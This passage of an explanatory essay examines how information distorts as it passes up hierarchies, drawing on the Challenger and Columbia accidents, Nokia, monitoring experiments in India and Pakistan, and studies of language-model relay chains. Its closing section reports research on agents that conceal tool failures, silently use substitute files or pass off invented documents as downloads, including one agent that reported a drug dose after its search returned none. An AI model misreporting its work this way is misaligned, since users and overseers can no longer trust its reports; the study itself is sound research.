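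The engineers' analysis did change on its way up. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board criticized a slide with a reassuring title about how conservative the test data were. The slide's last line gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. Readers had to work out for themselves that the foam was 640 times as large as the test pieces, which made the tests a poor guide. A manager then summarized the analysis for the team in charge of the mission, which concluded that the foam did not threaten the flight.

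March and Simon's concept of uncertainty absorption fits this well, because the conclusion was passed up without the doubts about it. Career caution could also lead to a similar slide, but the slide can be explained without it. If information had been lost steadily at every layer, the conclusion would have been damaged too.

According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that explains both shuttle accidents in terms of structural secrecy, so that chapter is not independent support for her account.

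### Fear at Nokia

The evidence for fear is much stronger at the phone maker Nokia, whose share of the world smartphone market fell from 49 percent in 2007 to 34 percent in 2010. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) draws on 76 interviews with managers, engineers and outside experts. Top managers feared competitors and shareholders, while middle managers feared their superiors and one another. The chairman, chief executive until 2006, had a reputation for shouting at people in front of their colleagues.

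Interviewees described a demonstration that faked progress, managers who hid bad usability results, and people who waited for others to mention problems first. Top managers came to believe that Nokia's technology was further along than it was. Honest retelling doesn't explain the faked demonstration, and too many layers can't be the whole explanation either, because managers of the software units dealt directly with top managers.

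As the career view predicts, a few middle managers at Nokia who had enough money and achievements of their own not to depend on their positions felt less fear than their peers. This doesn't show that they reported more bad news, however. Other interviewees described something closer to discomfort than fear. One manager, for example, didn't want people to see him as mean for criticizing their hard work.

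Some of the optimism was sincere. Several middle managers thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked a fast data connection, and their superiors encouraged such confidence. One top manager said he couldn't admit publicly that Nokia's main operating system needed replacing, because he feared losing sales. Managers therefore withheld bad news from their subordinates as well as their superiors.

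Vuori and Huy took precautions against hindsight bias. They asked people at different levels about the same events and looked for documents from the time, including an employee's private notes from 2005 to 2007 that mentioned his fear. They also sent a summary to 331 former Nokia managers, and 34 of the 37 who replied confirmed the main findings. These replies add little support, since almost nine in ten managers didn't answer, and former middle managers may prefer an account that blames frightening bosses.

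### Warnings that came to nothing

All three records are accounts of failures. Mulloy testified that his level worked through many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore, and most of those problems presumably did no harm.

Suppose managers settle a dispute without telling their superiors before 31 of 100 launches, and one of those 31 launches ends in the only disaster. Investigators will find the suppressed warning, and it will look decisive, even though the other 30 suppressed warnings preceded safe launches. The warnings would still be worth hearing, because a launch with one carries a risk of about 3 percent, compared with 1 percent for all launches. But a superior who heard all 31 would struggle to tell which one to act on.

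Fear at Nokia may explain why reports were too positive, but it didn't prevent years of success. One manager dated the fear among her colleagues to the late 1990s, and the chairman ran the firm from 1992 to 2006, while it came to dominate its industry.

Hindsight also makes the evidence look clearer than it was. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern, and someone on the call pointed out that hot gas had got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. According to *System Effects*, anomalies were so routine on the shuttle that O-ring erosion and foam strikes did not seem like signals of danger until after the accidents. Vaughan's method carries the opposite risk, because a researcher who learns to see each step as the participants did may find every decision reasonable.

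The closest thing to a comparison case is the launch attempt on January 27, the day before the accident, which NASA called off because of high crosswinds. Schedule pressure and career risks can hardly have changed overnight, yet NASA stopped for a danger it could easily measure. That evening Thiokol proposed a measurable limit for the O-rings too, but Mulloy objected to creating a new launch criterion the night before a launch.

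## Whether channels that skip a level improve what the top learns

Two managers at Level III did not pass Thiokol's objection to launching Challenger up to the next level. A telephone line from the engineers to Aldrich, one level higher, would have bypassed them. Boisjoly, who argued against the launch in front of the customer, would probably have used it, but an engineer who thought himself too junior to stop a launch might not have.

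### Six ways around the middle

In a skip-level meeting, a senior manager talks with people two or more layers below her. An open-door policy leaves it to employees to come to her, and a hotline lets them call. She can also send an inspector or survey a sample of people. With direct measurement, she looks at a result, such as the money a bank has paid out, instead of asking for anyone's account of it. Each channel removes some causes of distortion and leaves others:

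| Channel | What it can remove | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-level meeting | Retelling and slanting by the managers in between | Fear and discomfort in front of a more powerful boss |
| Open door | The same | The same, plus the silence of everyone who stays away |
| Hotline | Retelling, and fear if callers are anonymous | The silence of people who expect no response |
| Inspector | Slanting by the people under inspection | The inspector's own motives and mistakes |
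| Survey | Retelling, and fear if answers are anonymous | Anything the survey doesn't ask about |
| Direct measurement | Slanting and forgetting by everyone who would have reported | Anything nobody can count |

The basic case for these channels follows from Williamson's formula. If each link passes on 90 percent of a finding, the director would hear 90 percent of it directly from a technician, instead of 73 percent through three links. This assumes that the technician is as frank with the director as with her team lead.

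It also assumes that the director has time. Meeting each of 100 technicians for half an hour a month would take 50 hours. If she instead meets ten a month, chosen at random, and 20 technicians know about a problem, she has a 90 percent chance of meeting at least one of them. If only one technician knows, as with the cracked parts, the chance is 10 percent. Skip-level meetings are therefore much better at revealing widespread problems, such as a bullying manager, than problems only one person has noticed.

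Channels that rely on people coming forward can mislead a director badly. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring*, give the example of India's subsidized food system. It serves hundreds of millions of people and loses about 32 percent of its supplies before they reach them, but it registered only 8,292 complaints between 2012 and 2016. Anyone judging the system by its complaints would have thought it nearly perfect. Periodic government surveys avoid this problem by sampling people, but they are usually too small, infrequent and slow to be used for managing staff.

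Some firms have reported good results from skip-level meetings. *Skip-Level Meetings* (Blacher, 2026) notes that publications from 1974 and 1985 described meetings at the aircraft maker Lockheed that produced recommendations and savings worth more than the meetings cost. Firms have more reason to publicize such successes than failures, so field experiments are better evidence.

### Calling the farmers

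In May 2018 the Indian state of Telangana began giving farmers money for seeds, fertilizer and labor before the monsoon. It had to deliver paper checks worth about $0.9 billion to 5.7 million farmers. Local agricultural officers organized a meeting in each village to hand them out. They also recorded which checks they had distributed, but uploaded these records late and faced no penalty for errors.

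Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state to test a way of getting information from farmers without going through the officers. They randomly chose 122 of the 498 officers and used the other 376 as a comparison group. Before distribution began, the state's commissioner of agriculture told the chosen officers by video conference that a call center would telephone at least 100 of the farmers each was responsible for. The callers would ask whether and when the farmers had received their checks and whether anybody had demanded a bribe. The officers and their supervisors would then receive a report with a color-coded rating.

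The call center completed 22,127 calls, averaging four minutes each. Muralidharan and colleagues measured the effect using bank records of every check that farmers cashed. In the comparison areas, 69 percent of farmers had cashed their checks when the monsoon arrived and 83 percent eventually did. The announcement raised the first share by 2.4 percentage points and the second by 1.3. The second increase meant that 7.8 percent fewer farmers never got their money, at a cost of 3.6 cents for each additional dollar delivered. Farmers whose phone numbers the state didn't have seem to have benefited about as much as the others, so officers apparently didn't concentrate on people who might get a call.

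Officers must have worked harder because they expected their superiors to find out how they had done, not because of the ratings themselves. Supervisors received the ratings in July, when farmers had already cashed 95 percent of the checks they would ever cash, and the gap between the two groups didn't change afterward. In the earlier model of the team lead's choice, the calls raised $q$, the chance of discovery. The experiment therefore shows that a direct channel can improve work before anyone at the top receives information through it. It doesn't show whether the officers' own reports became more honest.

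The top could have learned from the calls, because farmers' answers about whether they had cashed their checks matched bank records in 88.6 percent of cases. About 62 percent would have matched by chance, since about three quarters of the farmers reached by phone had cashed their checks by then. Muralidharan and colleagues judged the calls reliable enough to identify officers who needed a push, but not to justify serious action against an officer after a single round.

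### Photographs from rural clinics

Senior officials in Punjab, Pakistan, had trouble finding out whether anyone was at work in the province's 2,496 rural clinics. Government inspectors were supposed to visit each clinic monthly and fill in a paper form, which district staff typed into a spreadsheet and condensed into a monthly report. Callen, Gulzar and colleagues (2020) found in *Data and Policy Decisions* that only 23 percent of clinics had received their required inspection. When the researchers' own staff visited unannounced, they found doctors present at 24 percent of clinics.

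Callen and colleagues helped the health department replace the forms with a smartphone app in 18 randomly chosen districts, while 17 others kept the old system. The app recorded the time and place of each inspection and required a photograph of the inspector with all the staff marked present. It sent the data straight to an online dashboard that both the district's senior health official and the province's health secretary could see. The inspectors were still part of the hierarchy, but nobody between them and the secretary could rewrite what they recorded.

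After six months, inspectors had visited 52 percent of clinics in the districts with the app during the previous month, compared with 26 percent in the other districts. After a year, the figures were 34 and 24 percent, a difference that could have been due to chance. There was no clear evidence that more inspections improved attendance among clinic staff in general.

In a second test, the researchers examined what happened when senior officials noticed the information. The dashboard flagged an inspection in red if at least three of a clinic's staff, normally seven people, had been absent. Only the researchers knew this rule. They compared clinics with exactly three absences to clinics with two. When the researchers' staff visited 11 to 25 days after the inspection, doctors were present at about 41 percent of the flagged clinics and 24 percent of the others. Attendance among other clinic staff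 did not rise.

This result is less secure than the one from Telangana. It rests on 130 reports, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 34 percentage points. The researchers also had to choose how many days to give officials to react, although they found similar effects for a wide range of choices. The color added almost nothing to what officials could already see, because the dashboard showed the number of absences either way. If the result is right, it suggests that officials had lacked a reason to look at one row among hundreds.

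Senior officials' ability to deal with an absent doctor depended on politics. *The Political Economy of Public Sector Absence* (Callen, Gulzar and colleagues, 2022) reports that politicians in Punjab routinely protected doctors from punishment. According to VoxDev's *Politics and patronage exacerbate public sector absenteeism*, senior officials could raise attendance only in places with strong political competition and among doctors without political connections. In other cases, they could know that a doctor was absent and be unable to do anything about it.

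### Why an open line can make managers hire badly

In *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* (2004), the economists Guido Friebel and Michael Raith argued that a skip-level channel can harm a firm even if everything that passes through it is true. They consider a manager who might lose her job to a talented subordinate and can protect herself by hiring people who are no threat. A strict chain of command, in which subordinates may communicate only with their immediate superior, removes the threat and so her reason to hire badly.

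In an earlier version, *Strategic Recruiting and the Chain of Command* (2000), a director hires a manager, who turns out to be either good or bad at the job and soon learns which. The manager then hires a team lead, and the more effort she puts into recruiting, the more likely she is to find a good one. The two carry out a project. The director sees whether it succeeds but can't tell who contributed what.

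If the team lead is good and the manager is bad, the team lead can prove to the director that he is better than the manager. His message gets through with probability $\phi$, which is 0 under a strict chain of command and 1 if communication is completely open. If the director receives the message, she promotes him to the manager's job. Otherwise, the director keeps the manager after a success and replaces her after a failure.

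A good manager has nothing to fear from a good team lead, who only makes success more likely. A bad manager faces a conflict. Suppose her project succeeds 60 percent of the time with a good team lead and 30 percent with a bad one. With a good team lead, she keeps her job only if the project succeeds and his message doesn't get through, which has a probability of $0.6(1-\phi)$. With a bad one, the probability is 0.3. Under a strict chain of command, a good team lead doubles her chance of staying. If $\phi$ is 0.8, he cuts it from 30 to 12 percent. In general she is safer with a bad team lead once

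$$\phi > 1 - \frac{q_{bb}}{q_{bg}}$$

where $q_{bg}$ is a bad manager's chance of success with a good team lead and $q_{bb}$ her chance with a bad one. Here the threshold is one half.

To see what this does to the director's information, let the manager's cost of finding a good team lead with probability $p$ be $0.3p^2$, on a scale where keeping her job is worth 1. If nobody checks her choice, her best $p$ is $0.5-\phi$, or zero if that is negative. The results for a bad manager are:

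| Chance that a message gets through | Chance that she hires a good team lead | Chance that the project succeeds | Chance that the director learns he is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 45% | 0% |
| 25% | 25% | 38% | 6% |
| 50% or more | 0% | 30% | 0% |

When the line is fully open, the director learns as little as when it is closed, because bad managers have hired nobody who could use it. Their projects also fail more often. The line helps catch bad managers only if it is partly open, and even then it leaves the firm with weaker teams.

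Friebel and Raith proved that completely open communication can be best only if at least one of three conditions holds. The first is that the director has some control over whom the manager hires. This discourages hiring an obviously weak candidate, though the manager can still withhold training from a strong one, rate him badly or take credit for his ideas. The second is that future production matters more than current production, which makes it very valuable to find a bad manager early. The third is that openness has some other benefit. A firm that opens communication mainly to hear about cracked parts, rather than to find better managers, may well meet the third condition.

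The problem is also smaller if a manager has little to lose when she is replaced. Friebel and Raith therefore expect more open communication in firms where pay follows the market instead of rising steeply with rank. If the difference in pay is small and success is easy to verify, the firm can compensate a manager who loses her job despite a successful project. It could also promote people by seniority, but then it would have to keep some bad managers.

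The result depends on the model's assumption that only a good team lead can expose a bad manager, which he does by proving that he is better. If any subordinate could expose her, hiring a weak one would not protect her. Farmers in Telangana needed no special ability to report whether their checks had arrived, and an officer could not replace them with less capable witnesses. Direct measurement and calls to the people an organization serves should therefore do less damage to hiring than a channel through which subordinates compete for their bosses' jobs.

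The management literature that Friebel and Raith cite as support shows resistance to open channels more clearly than it shows bad hiring. Middle managers often feel threatened by a superior's open-door policy. In a 1979 survey of formal complaint procedures, superiors almost always upheld the decisions employees had complained about. They may have been protecting the chain of command, but they may also have wanted to preserve the managers' authority, or many of the complaints may have been weak.

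Better information at the top has another drawback if it leads senior managers to take over decisions from team leads, who then have less reason to investigate, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

### Going over the boss's head

Employees don't necessarily feel safer speaking to someone above their immediate boss. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (2010), James Detert and Linda Treviño conducted 89 interviews at a multinational technology company, in two manufacturing and two research units that had scored differently on a company survey's questions about speaking up. When employees explained why speaking up seemed risky or pointless, they mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as their immediate bosses.

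Detert and Treviño found that senior leaders influence employees indirectly as well as directly, so an employee may be wary of a leader she has hardly dealt with. Senior leaders can therefore cause the silence that a skip-level channel is meant to bypass. The count of mentions of leaders doesn't show how strongly each one affected what employees actually said, and all the interviews come from one company.

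When people go around a boss, they have often tried the boss first. The communication researcher Jeffrey Kassing analyzed questionnaires from about 150 employees in a large US city. According to strategy+business' *Why Employees Break the Chain of Command*, the most common reason for going higher was that a supervisor had responded to a concern with indifference or a broken promise. Poor management of things such as schedules or performance reviews came second, and misconduct such as harassment came third.

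Kassing also found that some employees felt they had to stress how unethical or serious a problem was to justify breaking the chain of command. If they do the same when they talk to the senior manager, the channel adds its own distortion. The senior manager may then get reports that are too mild through the hierarchy and too severe around it. For example, a director who hears "minor defects" from a manager and "a scandal" from a technician still doesn't know how many parts are cracked.

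How leaders respond when employees speak up affects whether anyone tries again. Detert and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, found that speaking up to leaders helps a unit when those leaders are receptive and have the power to act. It can hurt the unit when they do nothing, because the next attempt becomes harder. An open-door policy that leads to no action may therefore leave a firm worse off than having no such policy, since employees who had only suspected that speaking up was futile now have evidence.

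### The managers who stay outside

Blacher surveyed 25 first-level managers of software engineers at US technology firms about skip-level meetings, using an online questionnaire with mostly open-ended questions. All but one supported the idea, although Friebel and Raith's argument suggests that managers would dislike it. Of the 23 who had experience of such meetings, 19 valued the way their firm ran them.

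Most of the managers also preferred not to attend. Several thought their engineers would speak more freely without them, and one said he got better feedback when he stayed away. Another had learned things from his boss that his engineers would never have told him directly. The one manager who opposed the meetings felt that they took away some of his authority and were a sign that his boss didn't trust him.

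Managers did mind hearing nothing afterward. Four of the seven who were left out of both the meetings and the follow-up worried that the meetings would put them and their superiors at cross purposes. Only one of the eight who stayed away from the meetings but took part in the follow-up had this worry.

These groups are very small, and the managers may have been unusually willing to discuss the subject. They also worked in an industry where it had long been easy to find another well-paid job, which Blacher thinks may have made them more tolerant. That explanation fits Friebel and Raith's model, in which a manager with little to lose has no reason to fear a talented subordinate. Managers' approval doesn't show that their superiors learned anything important. Showing that would require a comparison with facts from another source, like the bank records in Telangana.

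### Proof, protection and a reader who can act

The channels that worked best carried information someone could check. A bank record or a photograph with a time and place makes the exaggeration Kassing described difficult, and it lets a senior official act without first deciding whom to believe. Boisjoly would have had a weaker case on a direct line to Aldrich because he couldn't quantify his concern, but Aldrich would at least have known that the contractor's engineers were worried.

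People also have to be able to report safely. Friebel and Raith retell the case of David Edwards, a manager at the bank Citicorp, who reported illegal practices to his boss. His boss told him to forget it, so Edwards went higher and eventually reached the board of directors. The board acted against the practices and also fired Edwards for being disruptive. The top learned the truth, but his colleagues had good reason not to copy him.

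The farmers in Telangana ran much less risk. They did not work for the officers, and the call center chose whom to call, so no farmer had to decide to complain. The reports gave only totals for each officer's area. A director can get some of the same protection by choosing at random whom she meets, so that a meeting doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

Finally, somebody senior has to notice the information and have the power to use it. In Punjab, red flags drew attention to the information, but political protection of doctors could keep officials from acting on it. The province later tried to improve both how it collected information and how that information reached the top. According to PSPU's *Secondary Healthcare*, a page from a unit of the province's health department, the government hired separate monitors to visit health facilities and coordinators to cross-check their data, and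 it presents the main results to the chief minister at regular meetings.

A flag is also a crude filter. A clinic whose doctor was absent stayed unflagged if only one other person was absent. Skipping the middle layers moves the choice of what to leave out from managers, who may have motives to distort what they report but also know the work, to whoever designs the dashboard.

The test record for the cracked parts would convince the director, but only one technician tested them, so everybody would know who had sent it. The firm could avoid this by sending all test records to the director's office automatically and flagging every delivery in which three or more of the ten tested parts are cracked. Nobody would have to decide to report bad news. But if the firm receives 50 ordinary deliveries a month with a fault rate of 10 percent, the rule will flag three or four of them by chance. It will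 also miss almost four in ten deliveries whose true fault rate is 30 percent. Changing who reads the results can't reduce these errors, but testing more parts from each delivery would reduce both.

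## Whether language models distort messages they pass along

Chains of language models let researchers study retelling almost in isolation. In most of the experiments described here, a model starts afresh at each step with only an instruction and the previous message. Forgetting over time and career ambition play no role, so if messages still change, distortion can occur without them. However, training gives models tendencies to write in certain ways, which may shift messages in a particular direction.

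### Older models in long chains

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times in a row. They used 150 texts each from news articles, book summaries and film scripts. One news story, translated through Thai, began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle. It ended with a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

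To measure accuracy, the researchers split each new version into single statements, and another model checked each statement against the original. The score counts what a text gets wrong, so a text that leaves facts out can still score well. When Meta's Llama translated news stories, they lost accuracy about four and a half times as fast through Thai as through French. Accuracy fell faster still in more complicated chains. When two models shared the work and every round went through both French and Thai, about 6 percent of statements were correct after ten rounds. With four intermediate languages, the figure was 5 percent. Both chains ended at 4 percent, so the added languages changed how fast accuracy fell but not the final accuracy.

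In smaller tests with 30 news stories, it helped to use a stricter prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail. It also helped to lower the "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy in translation through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, while at the highest setting it kept falling. This is probably because a model with almost no randomness gives the same output when it gets the same input, so once a text comes back from translation unchanged, it will come back unchanged in every later round.

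Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, looked at where chains settle. They sent 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, using six models and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They measured toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length at each step, and then fitted a line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value:

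$$x_{\text{final}} = I + s\,x_{\text{initial}}$$

If $s$ is between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves every text toward the same value, $I/(1-s)$. The strength of this pull is $1-s$. For example, if the property is difficulty in years of schooling, with $I = 9$ and $s = 0.4$, a text that starts at 5 years reaches 11 after one chain, 13.4 after a second, and eventually settles at 15.

Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero. GPT-3.5 tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini tended to lengthen them. These shifts were strongest when models had to continue a text and weakest when they only had to rephrase it. Rephrasing, the instruction closest to passing on a report, also left the spread of positive and negative texts fairly intact, so the experiment gives little reason to think that retelling alone makes reports more positive.

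Some of the pull came from training. Perez and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning, and the tuned versions seemed to move more strongly toward harmless language. In an earlier chain experiment, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) found that models favored much the same material as people do, including gender stereotypes, threats and negative information.

These results show that retelling can ruin a message even without a motive to distort it. They don't show how much a current system loses in practice, because all the figures come from superseded models and few firms would translate a report 100 times.

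### What the instruction asks for

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of studies that simulate human groups with language models, includes a repeat of a telephone-game experiment that had reported high fidelity. The original instructions told each model to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". The repeat used 100 chains of 15 GPT-3.5 agents with this phrase, 100 without it, and 100 with an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Messages drifted from the original significantly faster without the phrase than with it. They did not differ significantly from messages in the deliberately inaccurate chains (p = 0.079), but this is weak evidence that the two conditions were alike.

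The audit treats the phrase as a flaw because the original study made claims about how models behave by default. For someone building a chain of agents, including the phrase is a useful design choice. Either way, a claim that models relay messages faithfully means little unless it states the instruction they were given. People seem to respond less to such instructions, since telling students to be exact when they retold stories preserved only a few more details.

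Two 2026 experiments with newer models produced very different results under different instructions. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100 chains of 100 steps using Gemini 3.0 Flash, which Google has since followed with newer versions. They told each agent to share the important parts of a message with the next. The message was an invented news article about library renovations containing 26 facts, quotations and qualifications. On average, 8.8 of these survived, and the text shrank from 195 words to about 50.

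About two thirds of the items disappeared within the first 20 steps, and then the losses nearly stopped. If every step had removed the same share, as in Williamson's formula, almost nothing would have survived to the end. The name of the city always survived, while hedges and claims had a half-life of one step. The technician's suspicion that a supplier changed its material is the kind of statement that would disappear at the first link.

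Ghafouri and Ferrara also relayed ten texts about artificial sweeteners that made the same points with different degrees of confidence. On a confidence scale from 0 to 10, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, so a reader at the end of the chain could hardly tell which claims had been tentative. In another of their studies, emotional language became milder, particularly when it expressed moral anger or similar negative feelings. A model with nothing at stake might therefore soften an alarming report about cracked parts, but it would probably tone down a boast too. Readers found the relayed texts more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts from them.

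*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) tested briefs that were closer to work reports. Each contained 12 facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a delivery, such as the deadline and who was responsible. Agents passed each brief along six times, with instructions to reissue it in full. DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved at least 97 percent of the facts in every format tested, and all of them when also told to keep names, numbers and codes word for word. Asking the model to analyze the brief at every step before passing it on changed accuracy by less than two percentage points.

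A much smaller and older model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, preserved only 61 to 82 percent of the facts, depending on the format. With the word-for-word instruction, it had 96 percent of them correct after the first step but lost more than 14 points over the next five. When it had to put the facts into a form with fixed fields, it lost 20 percent while filling in the form and less than five points more while copying it in later steps.

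The experiments by Zeng and by Ghafouri and Ferrara differ in models, texts and length, so the instruction can't explain the whole gap between their results. But Zeng's result with the stronger model shows that a capable model can pass on a short list of facts almost perfectly if nobody asks it to leave anything out. That is hard to reconcile with van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's view that some alteration at every handover is close to unavoidable.

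### Reports on unfinished work

Most reports have to leave something out, and an agent may have to write one before it understands what it has seen. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studied this with 56 small games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and the lamps indicate how to set the dials. Each attempt scores between zero and five points. Agents usually fail without any information but nearly always succeed when given a note of at most 300 characters from the game's designer, so a note that short can hold all the rules.

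Liu had one agent make eight attempts, remembering all of them, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that each made one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain, where the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent had on its third or fourth attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 4.12 points over the last four attempts in the chain and 4.57 with its own memory.

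Two further arrangements show where the loss comes from. These are the average scores of another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where it lost the most:

| What an agent has to work from | Average score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note based on the full record of all earlier attempts | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier attempts | 4.24 |

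A new agent with the full record did as well as the agent that had made all the attempts, so changing agents did not lower the score. Shortening the record to 300 characters lowered it by 0.8 points. Writing each note from the previous note instead of the full record lowered it by another 1.8 points, or 70 percent of the total loss. This share is probably exaggerated because it comes from the ten worst games, some of which will have had unlucky chains of notes. Across all 56 games, notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost, which is still more than half.

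Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found the same pattern when people summarized summaries. Liu offers a reason this happens when the work is unfinished. A correct fact in one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes survived into the next note 89 percent of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14 percent of the time. If a rule takes several attempts to see, each agent observes a small part of the evidence, doesn't recognize its importance and leaves it out. There was almost no loss in games that the model could solve within two attempts.

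The same could happen in the firm. If ten technicians each find one cracked part from the same delivery, each may reasonably not report which delivery the part came from. Nobody above them can then trace the ten cracks to that delivery, even if every report is honest and accurate.

Better instructions helped little here. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.98 when it had to revise the previous note instead of writing a new one, and 1.57 when it had to list what it had confirmed, ruled out or left open. Raising the limit to 1,500 characters lifted its score to 3.83. Zeng's agents already had the facts and only needed to keep them, whereas Liu's agents couldn't report something they hadn't worked out, whatever their instructions.

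People may do better than language models. In a 2021 experiment by Tessler and others, chains of eight people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. Liu cautions that the settings differ, since the agents met a new version of the game each time and couldn't just pass on a winning route. The games are also artificial, and other researchers can't easily check the results because the code isn't public.

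### Copying instead of retelling

People and language models both shorten the messages they pass on and shift their content toward what they expect. But software can attach the original file to a message without a model rewording it, so every copy is identical. A firm can forward documents too, but its director has no time to read them all. A language model agent reads far faster, so it needs a paraphrase mainly when the original is longer than it can handle at once or contains too much irrelevant material.

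Exact copying also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced the name of the person responsible for a task with a wrong one halfway through chains of the small model. The wrong name remained at the end of 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the format, and did not detectably damage the other facts. No agent could have corrected it, because nothing else in the brief indicated the right name, though a manager who knows the technicians might have noticed the mistake.

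Asking several agents for a summary is a weaker check than asking several people if the agents are copies of one model, because they are likely to make similar mistakes. Suppose the errors in single summaries have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation $\rho$ with one another. The error in the average of $N$ summaries then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

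With $\sigma = 4$ points and independent errors, averaging 25 summaries reduces the typical error to 0.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is still 2.9 points, and averaging 100 summaries would barely reduce it further. The sweetener texts show how strong a shared tendency can be, since they moved toward the same level of confidence whether they started above or below it. In contrast, different chains of human conversations about triclosan became less alike.

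Using different models can help when their tendencies differ, as GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o-mini's did on length, but it doesn't always. When Mohamed and colleagues used two models in one chain of French translations, the result was worse than with either model alone.

Developers can replace a long record with a short summary and a pointer to the original, but this works only if the next agent follows the pointer. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents answered questions using a chemistry simulator whose reports were up to 846,800 characters long. Some agents received the whole report, while others received a table of contents and could open the sections they wanted. Given only the table of contents, GPT models often left the report unopened and answered from a second file instead. In one example, the agent truncated the value it read in that file and gave a different answer than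 it had with the full report. Adding an instruction that named the report as the authoritative source solved this problem, and GPT-5.2 became as accurate as it had been with the full text.

If a subagent runs 40 software tests and three fail, it needn't describe the failures in its own words. The testing program can send its list of failures directly to the orchestrator and the person who asked, alongside the subagent's summary. The list will be exact, but it can't include failures in tests the subagent never ran.

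## Whether agents without careers conceal failure

A subagent has no promotion to win or job to lose, but it can still tell its orchestrator that every test passed when it could not run some of them. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues found that such reports were common. They named the behavior "agentic upward deception", taking the idea from research on human subordinates, including Athanassiades's.

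### Eleven models and five obstacles

Guo and colleagues gave agents built on 11 models 200 short tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. The instructions never encouraged lying, but each task contained one of five obstacles:

- The tools for reading a file return error messages.
- The file opens but doesn't contain the answer.
- The file won't open, but a readable file with a similar name seems to contain the answer.
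- The agent has to download a document and then do a second task, but it has no download tool.
- The agent has to do the same with a document that doesn't exist.

Another model judged whether the agent's final response disclosed the problem. Agents could guess or even invent a document and still count as honest, as long as they gave some hint that they had done so. The results varied widely between models:

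| Obstacle | Behavior counted | Lowest rate | Median model | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken reading tools | Didn't report the failure | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 67.5% | 97.5% (Kimi-K2) |
| Irrelevant file | Didn't report that the answer was missing | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 75% | 90% (Kimi-K2) |
| Similar file nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 57.5% | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
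| No download tool | Didn't report the failure | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.5% | 97.5% (two models) |
| No download tool | Passed off an invented file as the download | 5% (two models) | 22.5% | 42.5% (Kimi-K2) |
| Nonexistent document | Didn't report the failure | 0% (GPT-5) | 62.5% | 82.5% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |
| Nonexistent document | Passed off an invented file as the download | 0% (GPT-5) | 52.5% | 70% (DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus) |

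When the document did not exist, GPT-5 also often wrote a substitute, but it always labeled the text as synthetic. Guo and colleagues credit the measures against deception that OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model and made it safer). However, when the document existed but the agent had no download tool, GPT-5 failed to report the problem in 72.5 percent of cases.

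Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models that had concealed the most. These are the shares of cases in which the agents didn't disclose the problem, before and after each change:

| Change | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Kimi-K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a strict answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Dropping the task that follows the download | 90% → 70% | 90% → 76% | 62.5% → 60% |
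| Forbidding guesses and asking for problems to be reported | 64% → 25% | 83% → 50% | 77.5% → 30% |

A strict format might require the agent to pick one of several options or reply only with structured data. It may leave no room for the important fact, just as the technician's form had no field for the delivery. An agent that picks an option is then partly doing as it was told. The standard instructions in the software that ran the agents also included "Don't give up!", which Guo and colleagues regarded as ordinary practice. But the agents left a quarter to half of the problems unreported even when explicitly asked to be honest.

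### Whether "deception" is the right word

Guo and colleagues define upward deception by comparing the agent's final report $R$ with the record of its actions $\tau$. A function $\Phi$ scores either one against the user's goal $g$, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure. Deception occurs when

$$\Phi(R, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

This happens only when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. The definition doesn't include what the agent knew or intended, so an honest mistake would meet it. In the experiment, the judge didn't see the record of actions because the researchers had built the failure into each task.

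Some of the records suggest more than a mistake. In one case, the agent's search for a drug dose printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. The agent had the information that its search had failed, but this doesn't show that it meant to mislead the user.

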